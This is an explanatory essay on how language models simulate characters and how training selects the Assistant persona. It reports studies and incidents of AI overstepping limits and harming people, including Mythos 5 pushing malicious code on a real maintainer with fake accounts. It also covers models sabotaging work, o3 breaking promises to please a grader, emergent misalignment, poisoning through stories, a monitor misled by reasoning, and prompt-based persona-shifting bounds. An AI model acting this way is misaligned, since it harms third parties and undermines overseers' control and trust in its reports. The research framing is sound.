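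A false statement is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 times as likely in an unreliable document as in a reliable one. After one false statement, the odds that the document is reliable fall from 9:1 to 0.75:1, and the probability that the next statement is true falls to 64%. After three false statements, that probability is about 40%.

The predictor can make this inference only if it recognises that the earlier statements are false. Training therefore rewards a network for tracking what is true, even in documents where the right continuation is false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) develops this idea as the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis". The researchers gave Llama 3 8B a run of either true or false sentences, then had it complete sentences about which languages people speak. The earlier false sentences affected its predictions.

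Their theory also makes the less obvious prediction that, after false sentences, the direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones should push the model away from the correct answer. When they intervened on that direction, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even though the false sentences were still there. So the model seems to use its record of the truth to produce errors that suit the document. This resembles the experiment in which models accurately recorded where Alice lived while following an instruction to answer the opposite.

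Researchers can also use this sensitivity to measure what a model treats as true. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a statement after an introduction that calls it factually true with the probability after one that calls it factually false. If the model has learned which statements usually follow each introduction, the difference is evidence of whether the statement is true.

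However, a model might judge documents by what sounds true rather than what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this with example claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The test claims were common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that sorted claims by how true they sound would do badly on these. During training, models repeatedly switched between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true, so more training did not steadily improve their ability to tell the two apart. This matters for manipulation because someone who wants a model to trust an unreliable document can fill it with plausible falsehoods.

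### Role-play and the record of what is true

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny any knowledge of DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such role-play changes only the model's words or also its internal representation of truth. They used ten historical figures and five general types of people from the past. For each, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They compared these with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

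Researchers trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, then rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Prompts and example answers made the model play characters convincingly but had little effect on its scores on the probe. Further training on 300 answers written in character also had little effect.

Two other kinds of training changed more. *Open Character Training* trains a model to imitate answers based on a written description of the character's outlook, and then on the character's reflections about itself. *Emergent misalignment* is a side effect in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, here bad medical advice, also behaves badly in many other areas. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

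| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Stands by a false claim when challenged | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not exactly comparable. The first two concern beliefs from the character's own time. In the last row, the probe result covers claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the behavioural results cover a wider range of false claims.

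The mild challenge consisted of asking whether the model was sure and mentioning that many experts disagree. The lightly trained models usually gave up the claim, often while still speaking as the character. This supports the simulator account's distinction between the model and the characters it writes, because the model still represented the facts while writing a character who believed otherwise. Heavier training made the distinction less clear, because a character that starts as a performance can, with enough training, begin to change what the network represents as true.

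The probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The false statements that suited the character scored 0.43 after light training, which had raised their score by only 0.05. They must have scored about 0.38 before the model played any character, well above the average for false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

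Adding context can also change a probe's readings for reasons unrelated to belief. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured the vector that separates true statements from false ones in a Llama model. On one set of statements, the vector grew by 55% when only the true statements came with added context, and by 61% when only the false ones did. Since it grew either way, some of the change probably reflects the presence of context. An experimenter therefore can't simply compare a probe's raw scores for a statement on its own and inside a story. Sturgeon and colleagues used differences between matched statements instead.

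Their experiments also leave out truth within a story. Darwin's mistaken beliefs were still about the real world, and a probe that only separates true from false has no category for Lyon as the capital in a novel. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a class of statements that are neither true nor false, using fictional cities, medicines from invented encyclopedias and words from made-up languages such as Dothraki. But showing that a model keeps all three kinds of truth apart would require a story like Claire's. Changing the model's record of her belief should change where she sends her letter, while the ministers remain in Lyon.

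### Is an invented answer a kind of fiction?

Models also invent things when nobody has asked for a story, which researchers call *hallucination*. Defenders of the simulator account can treat this as fiction too, set in a world where the answer exists. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* includes reviews of imaginary films, one of them in the voice of Spock, the *Star Trek* character. Since Spock is fictional, one reader saw no reason to favor a world without the film. Another reader pointed out that anyone asked to write Spock's review of "Warp Drives for Dummies" would make up the book's contents.

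The post's author preferred an explanation based on the training text. People who haven't seen a film rarely post online to say so, so the text contains many opinions about films and few admissions of ignorance. The author also got the model to write a confident comparison of two websites that didn't exist. A reader replied that this was still simulation, but of a sample skewed toward situations in which people have answers.

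The two sides are closer than they seem, because the formula for conditioning already accounts for a shortage of people admitting ignorance. Its P(s) term is how common a situation is in the training text. They disagree mainly about whether calling the result a "world" adds anything. One defender conceded that such reframing is possible in essentially all cases, so the account again risks explaining anything after the fact.

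To avoid this, defenders would have to make further predictions. For example, if the model is continuing a world in which the film exists, the film should have the same director when the user asks about it again ten turns later. The model should also invent fewer answers when the prompt makes the speaker less likely to know them.

Some explanations of hallucination don't involve worlds. A reader of Manheim's *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* blamed post-training, in which people tend to prefer an attempted answer to "I don't know". The reader also suggested that sampling could contribute, because once the model happens to draw a wrong token, the most likely next words are ones that fit the mistake. Manheim agreed that generating one token at a time is part of the problem. He suspected that hallucination would mostly disappear if a model could compare continuations of 50 tokens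 before choosing the first few, though this would take far too much computation.

Leading models now differ widely in how often they invent answers. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026, they guessed on between 4% and 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that they didn't know. The measure doesn't count correct answers, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

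The developers of leading models all train them on enormous amounts of human text, so a shortage of admissions of ignorance online can't easily explain this range. Much of the difference probably comes from post-training. Even if post-training selects a character who admits ignorance, that isn't enough by itself. A professor in a novel knows whatever the plot requires, but a reliable assistant has to say "I don't know" when the network lacks the fact. The network therefore needs some record of which facts it has learned, which no description of a character can supply.

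### When a model treats a real person as fictional

Users sometimes put a forbidden request in a story to get a model to comply, but a model can also invent the story itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

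*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted. The model called its targets "personas" in its reasoning. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) quotes a passage in which the model judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real". The model still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

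One possible excuse is that the model thought it was playing a game. In July, Anthropic explained three similar incidents in its own tests this way because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. The LessWrong post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* (2026) objected that people need a better account of what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

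If the excuse were true and the model attacked because it took the maintainer for a fictional character, evidence that he was real should have made it attack less often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at UK AISI by replaying the incident without internet access. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary so that it fits in the context window. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while another program generated realistic responses to its actions.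 Separately, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

The added evidence that somebody would get hurt changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparations as continuing, so not every run ended with a completed attack. Explicitly prohibiting the attack worked much better, though not reliably. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

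The overall attack rate is

P(attack) = P(attack | real) · P(real) + P(attack | fictional) · P(fictional)

where "real" and "fictional" are the ways the model might treat the maintainer. If the excuse were right, P(attack | real) would be low and the total would fall as P(real) rose. The total stayed where it was. A defender could argue that the evidence only changed how the model answered questions, and that while working on the task it still treated the maintainer as fictional. This is possible, because a direct question is a different context from the middle of a hacking exercise. But then the model failed to update on clear statements in its own context, which counts against the prediction that behaviour follows the evidence in the prompt.

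The model's reasons for calling the maintainer fictional were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument from the answers of the models they tested. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although that was the actual year. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas a model that was merely bad at weighing evidence should sometimes have made the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models. The researchers therefore suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that allow it to finish the task.

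In many runs, the models never gave the excuse. The models that attacked considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model.

Anthropic's study of its own incidents is mostly consistent with this. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. When the researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. It did stop when the evidence was unambiguous, so its view of whether the environment was real still had some influence on its actions. Anthropic also found that an AI monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that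 nothing was real.

These results come from cybersecurity exercises. The replays were simulations, although the target in the original incident was real. If Mythos 5 had noticed that the replays were simulated, it would have been right to treat the maintainer as fictional. But in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, it stated in fewer than 10% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs.

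In the same scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such a delivery in 32% of runs, but this rate is hard to interpret because the model said in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Newer Claude models attempted it far less often than Mythos 5, in 1% of runs for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. But they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would remain if the models thought nobody was testing them.

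A model that suspects it is in a simulation may see an attack as harmless because the people aren't real, but if it suspects an alignment test, it has a reason to behave well. Some models do harm whether or not they voice suspicion of a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI company where it objected to an experiment. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, though there were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference. Models also sometimes mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use.

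## How models simulate characters and how training selects one

According to the simulator account, the Assistant that attacked a real maintainer's project was one of many characters the network could have written. The training text includes many liars and fools, yet a chat model nearly always answers as the same courteous expert. One explanation is that post-training selects this character. This idea also gives a rule for predicting what else will change when developers train a model to behave differently.

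### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their theory the persona selection model. *Pre-training*, the next-token training that produces a base model, teaches a network to write many characters. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. On this theory, post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, but it remains a character.

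To predict what a training example will teach, the theory asks what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. If x is the prompt, y the answer and c a possible version of the Assistant, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. An honest Assistant leaves a security hole in 1% of its programs, and a malicious one in 50%. Each program with a hole in the training data then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. The first raises them from 1:99 to about 1:2, and the second to about 25:1. Each program without a hole roughly halves the odds. With a large dataset, the malicious Assistant becomes more probable than the honest one only if more than about 15% of the programs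 have holes.

The result is still a distribution over characters, so a later prompt can shift it further. Under the theory, post-training can also teach new skills, such as the syntax for using software tools, and the network can write the Assistant badly, as an intoxicated author might. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then told the user that this was incorrect, then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a failed attempt to reconcile conflicting beliefs about the Assistant. That may be right, but the theory becomes hard to refute if any behaviour unlike a person's can count as a failed simulation.

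Some odd behaviour fits the theory well. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have no reason to train for that, but it makes sense if the Assistant is built from human characters. This evidence is fairly weak, since any system that imitates human text might produce such a line. The theory's predictions about training are a better test.

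### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the side effect that bad medical advice had in the role-play experiments. After they trained GPT-4o to answer requests for Python programs with insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct answers in the same areas did not have this effect.

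According to the persona selection model, this happens because a malicious or sarcastic person might give such advice unprompted and would also answer other questions badly.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training erodes the model's safety training, but two results count against it. Wang and colleagues gave the same bad examples to a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training to erode, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Marks and colleagues cite a related result, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. A 19th-century author would say that, but it isn't unsafe, so erosion of safety training can't explain it.

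Safety training did make a difference when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores answers that the model itself produces. They rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. A score carries much less information than a written example, which suggests that the network already had a representation of bad characters that training could draw on. Before this training, o3-mini's written reasoning often included reminders that it was ChatGPT, but afterwards it sometimes included statements that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona.

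The proportion of bad data also mattered. With 6,000 examples in total, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the programs were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. The invented example above would lead us to expect a threshold, but so would many other theories.

Exact Bayesian updating explains less well how easily the effect disappeared. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on about 120 secure ones, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. In the invented example, 120 sound programs would be far too few to outweigh 6,000 flawed ones. Training evidently gives recent examples far more weight than their number justifies, so "selection" describes the direction of the change better than its size.

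### When the prompt asks for the bad behaviour

If training changes the Assistant according to what an answer implies about its character, then training on the same answer should have a different effect when the prompt changes. When a user explicitly asks for insecure code, an honest programmer and a malicious one might both supply it. P(y | x, c) is then similar for both, so training on the answer hardly changes the odds of one character over the other. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused no broad misconduct when the prompts said the code was for educational purposes.

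Developers have turned this into a method called *inoculation prompting*, in which they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out after training. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. They report that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but that explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented these effects.

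But the misconduct can return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models that had learned to write insecure code under a *system prompt* (the developer's instruction at the start of the context) describing an evil assistant. These models showed less misconduct in standard tests, but became misaligned when given new system prompts stating that they wrote insecure code. The same prompts did not misalign the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code. A developer who runs only the standard tests could therefore miss a problem that a user might trigger by describing something close to the training context.

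The persona selection model allows for some of this, because prompts also help to select the character. The educational case is harder to explain. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code framed as educational still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without that framing. A system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class also brought back broad misconduct in a small fraction of answers. If the framing had made the code innocent, mentioning a class shouldn't bring back a malicious character. Some of the association between insecure code and malice must have survived and become tied to the framing.

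### Features and vectors that carry a character

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* to see what bad training changes inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each activation vector into a small number of directions, called *features*, from a large dictionary. This one learned a dictionary of 2.1 million features from pre-training text. The researchers compared activations before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misconduct.

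Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks in which users ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misconduct in the badly trained models. So the middle reading of "simulates" holds for this aspect of character.

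The feature was also more active in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, which was too little for the misalignment tests to detect anything. Adding the feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, so it doesn't represent bad behavior in general. Adding a feature for satire did produce factual errors. Several of the ten features concerned sarcasm, and different bad datasets activated different combinations, so the change in the Assistant is more complicated than turning into one particular villain.

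In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Bad training also suppressed features connected with the model's identity as an assistant.

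*Persona vectors* are a simpler way to represent a trait. The experimenter has a model write some answers under a prompt that brings out the trait, such as cruelty, and others under a prompt that suppresses it. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the prompt. The vector v is the difference between the average activations of the remaining answers:

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

To strengthen the trait, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes. Marks and colleagues claim that training on an example resembles adding evidence to a prompt. They cite supporting evidence from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which both prompts and further training shifted activations along these vectors.

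Persona vectors appear early in pre-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted them at 17 stages in the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pre-training still changed the behaviour of the fully post-trained model. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction, so later training refined them considerably. Traits also developed at different speeds, with the vector for evil reaching its full effect early and humour barely emerging by the end of pre-training.

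A character can also be present in a base model without showing in its behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model a persona's values from the start of pre-training. On a test of those values, the resulting model scored almost the same as an ordinary one before post-training. After both received the same post-training, its score rose to 66.7%, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. This fits a theory that post-training draws out what pre-training has taught, but it also means that tests of a base model's behaviour can miss much of what the model will do after post-training.

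### Stories that change the Assistant

Training a model on stories about other characters can change how the Assistant behaves, even though such stories should have little effect if training examples are evidence about the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by training GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, the person seeking help insults the adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When the training data contained no such stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

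The Assistant also picked up preferences that no character had stated. In some stories, the adviser gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they disliked them. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 16% of the time. The rate was 66% for a model trained on stories in which the adviser seemed to like spreadsheets, and 43% for one trained on neutral stories.

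Characters that resembled the Assistant influenced it most. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. In the same situation, the Assistant talked about bees about 50% of the time and crows about 10% of the time. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed. The Assistant also adopted quirks more often from advisers whose mugs and sweatshirts suggested an elite university. Their quirks transferred at a rate of 49.6%, compared with 21.7% in stories that were identical except for the university's name.

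*Story Imprinting* argues that this complicates the persona selection model. The stories contained nothing directly about the Assistant, and pre-training is unlikely to have taught the model a ready-made character who talks about bees when told not to do something. The paper suggests instead that a network carries a pattern from one context to another when its internal states in the two contexts are similar enough.

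A defender of the persona selection model could reply that training can change the Assistant in two ways. It can change P(c), the probability of each character, or P(y | x, c), what a given kind of character does. The persona selection model is mainly about changes to P(c), but the bee stories seem to have taught the network something new about helpful people in general. On that reading, the Assistant is still a character, but we can't predict the effects of training just by asking what sort of person would give an answer, because the network may be learning a new fact about that sort of person.

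An attacker who can add text to the training data could also exploit this by planting a hidden behaviour through stories that never mention AI. A filter for descriptions of misbehaving AI systems would miss these stories. Whether the attack would work at scale is uncertain, because the effect on a base model was much weaker when the stories were mixed with ordinary pre-training text.

### Does anything besides the character have goals?

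Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the system might also pursue goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this and are uncertain across most of that range. One view pictures an alien wearing the Assistant as a mask. This alien is usually called a "shoggoth", after a monster in horror fiction.

| View | What has goals | What somebody who understood only the Assistant might miss |
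|---|---|---|
| Masked alien | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | The network could drop the character when that suits it |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to play | Switches between characters that serve the router's goal |
| Neutral operating system | Only the characters | Very little, if the network simulates the Assistant well |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | The actor might distort the role to suit its own aims |
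| Author | The implied writer of a story in which the Assistant appears | The plot might require a helpful character to become corrupt |

The router could let a system deceive people even when the character it is playing is honest. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so a test for dishonest intentions in the character would find none, but the answer would still mislead the user.

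Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most goals belong to characters. First, post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new. Second, the network can already write people with all kinds of goals, and training will probably reuse that ability because it is an easy way to produce an assistant's behaviour, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms and wings. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in networks that learned superhuman chess without seeing a human game. Both reasons could become weaker as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

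Chat models' behaviour outside a chat is evidence against the view that they are masked aliens with constant goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as if the request were a field in a programmer's notebook file, as a base model might. But in some other cases, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

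### The coin that favoured the Assistant

Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice offering two tasks, to be chosen by a coin toss. Heads meant a probability puzzle, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite tasks, and tails meant a program to help poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it within the user's turn. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 versions with different tasks, including some with heads and tails swapped. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

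A neutral simulator of a fair coin should do what the base model did, so post-training changed something beyond the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues accept that this rules out the view of post-trained models as pure predictors, but they argue that most of the other views are consistent with the result. On the masked alien view, the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. On the author view, the network may have learned to write stories in which events go the Assistant's way. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, while all the goals still belong to characters.

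A less interesting explanation is that post-training makes harmful text less likely everywhere. Marks and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when continuing a plain document of instructions for making anthrax, with no Assistant present. They suggest that a network could change without acquiring goals, for example by becoming like an operating system with a content filter. Repeating the coin experiment with two harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked, would help show whether the result comes from a filter or a preference.

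Someone who knew the Assistant's preferences could have predicted the result of the coin flip, but only by assuming that those preferences affect events the Assistant doesn't control. When developers use a post-trained model to simulate users or software, it may likewise produce outcomes the Assistant prefers more often than they would occur in reality.

### Why models play villains badly

A neutral simulator should also write a schemer as readily as a saint. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked 18 models and model variants to play 800 characters from fiction, divided equally into four moral levels. Other language models listed each departure from the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

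S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total of these ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character spoke, since longer dialogues give more chances for error.

The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was from flawed but good characters to egoists, who are selfish but not malicious. Models also tended to replace manipulation with open aggression. In one scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a battle of wits.

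Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and selfishness, for how badly models play villains. Their evidence is indirect because they didn't compare post-trained models with their base models. The ranking only partly supports their explanation. Claude models did poorly despite their high general ability, as the explanation predicts, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked lowest, and the paper doesn't single them out for strong safety training. Models also lost more points on loyal villains than on cruel ones, although only 23 villains were loyal. Some villains may be hard to write simply because they are complicated. The raters were also language models, which may judge villains badly for the same reasons they play them badly.

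If safety training is the cause, the result is evidence against the view that the model is a neutral simulator, but it fits the persona selection model fairly well. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, so the villain's lines may have come from the Assistant playing a part. A kind, honest person might well play a manipulator badly. Predicting such a performance would therefore require knowing the Assistant's character as well as the villain's.

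### Reinforcement learning and the grader's wishes

The coin and villain examples suggest that the Assistant's traits spread beyond the Assistant. Reinforcement learning could cause a different problem by training a model to aim for high scores from its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

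The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents implying, for example, that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

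R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that changes near 0% or 100% could still be seen. They trained the model to hold beliefs about a grader because a model that reads about one in its prompt may suspect it is being tested.

They applied the method to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law at later stages. When the documents described a conflict between any two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

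Another test of honesty had a model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then find that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late stage of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. If it had learned the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two stages.

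Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right party. But the evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. For instance, the early version broke fewer promises after either set of documents, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The percentages also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the models tested were unfinished versions without safety training.

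The result could still fit the persona selection model if reinforcement learning had turned the Assistant into a character who tries to score well with graders. Or the network might have acquired a goal of its own, which it would pursue through any character. Højmark and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. One test would be to have the trained copies play unrelated characters, such as a careless poet and an honest clerk, and check whether both write code to suit the grader.

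In either case, a description of the Assistant as honest would have been a poor predictor of whether the late version of o3 kept its promise. Predicting that would also have required knowing what the model believed about its grader. Marks and colleagues had warned that heavier post-training might make models less like characters, but they also wrote that their theory seemed to predict behaviour no less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

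## The mathematics of shifting a simulated character by prompt

If post-training only makes the Assistant more probable than other characters, a user can shift the odds back by supplying text that fits a worse character better than it fits the Assistant. Applying the formula that sums over possible situations to two characters shows how much text this takes.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a model's distribution over texts is a mixture of a well-behaved component P₊ and an ill-behaved component P₋:

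P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues as the ill-behaved component are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

The second factor is a product of ratios, one for each sentence. A sentence that is ten times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, given the sentences before it, multiplies the odds by ten. For example, if α were 0.1%, such sentences would have the following effect.

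| Sentences | Odds, bad to good | Probability of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 : 999 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 : 999 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 : 999 | 50% |
| 4 | 10,000 : 999 | 91% |
| 5 | 100,000 : 999 | 99% |

Each hostile sentence multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the probability barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. A tester who stopped after one sentence would find the model well behaved 99% of the time. Lowering α to one in a million would only delay even odds from three sentences to six. A sentence that is ten times as likely under P₊ cancels one hostile sentence.

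### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this calculation into a set of theorems that they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They assume a function B that scores any sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's expected score after a prompt s is the average of B over the next sentences it might write. The main theorem uses four numbers:

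- α, the *prior weight* of the ill-behaved component, as above.
- β, the *distinguishability* of the two components. When P₋ writes a text, each new sentence must favour P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as log(P₋/P₊) with natural logarithms. This must hold at every length. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the post-training formula.)
- γ, the *badness* of the ill-behaved component. It is a negative number, and the component's expected score must be γ or lower after every possible prompt.
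- ε, the *tolerance*, which sets how close to γ the whole model's expected score has to come.

Theorem 1 states that some prompt brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, and that a sufficient length for it, in sentences, is

n = (1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof has two steps. Texts of n sentences written by P₋ favour it by more than βn on average, so at least one of them must favour it by that much. For that text, P₊(s)/P₋(s) is at most e^(−βn). Wolf and colleagues then show that the model's expected score differs from the ill-behaved component's by at most

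2 · (1 − α)/α · P₊(s)/P₋(s)

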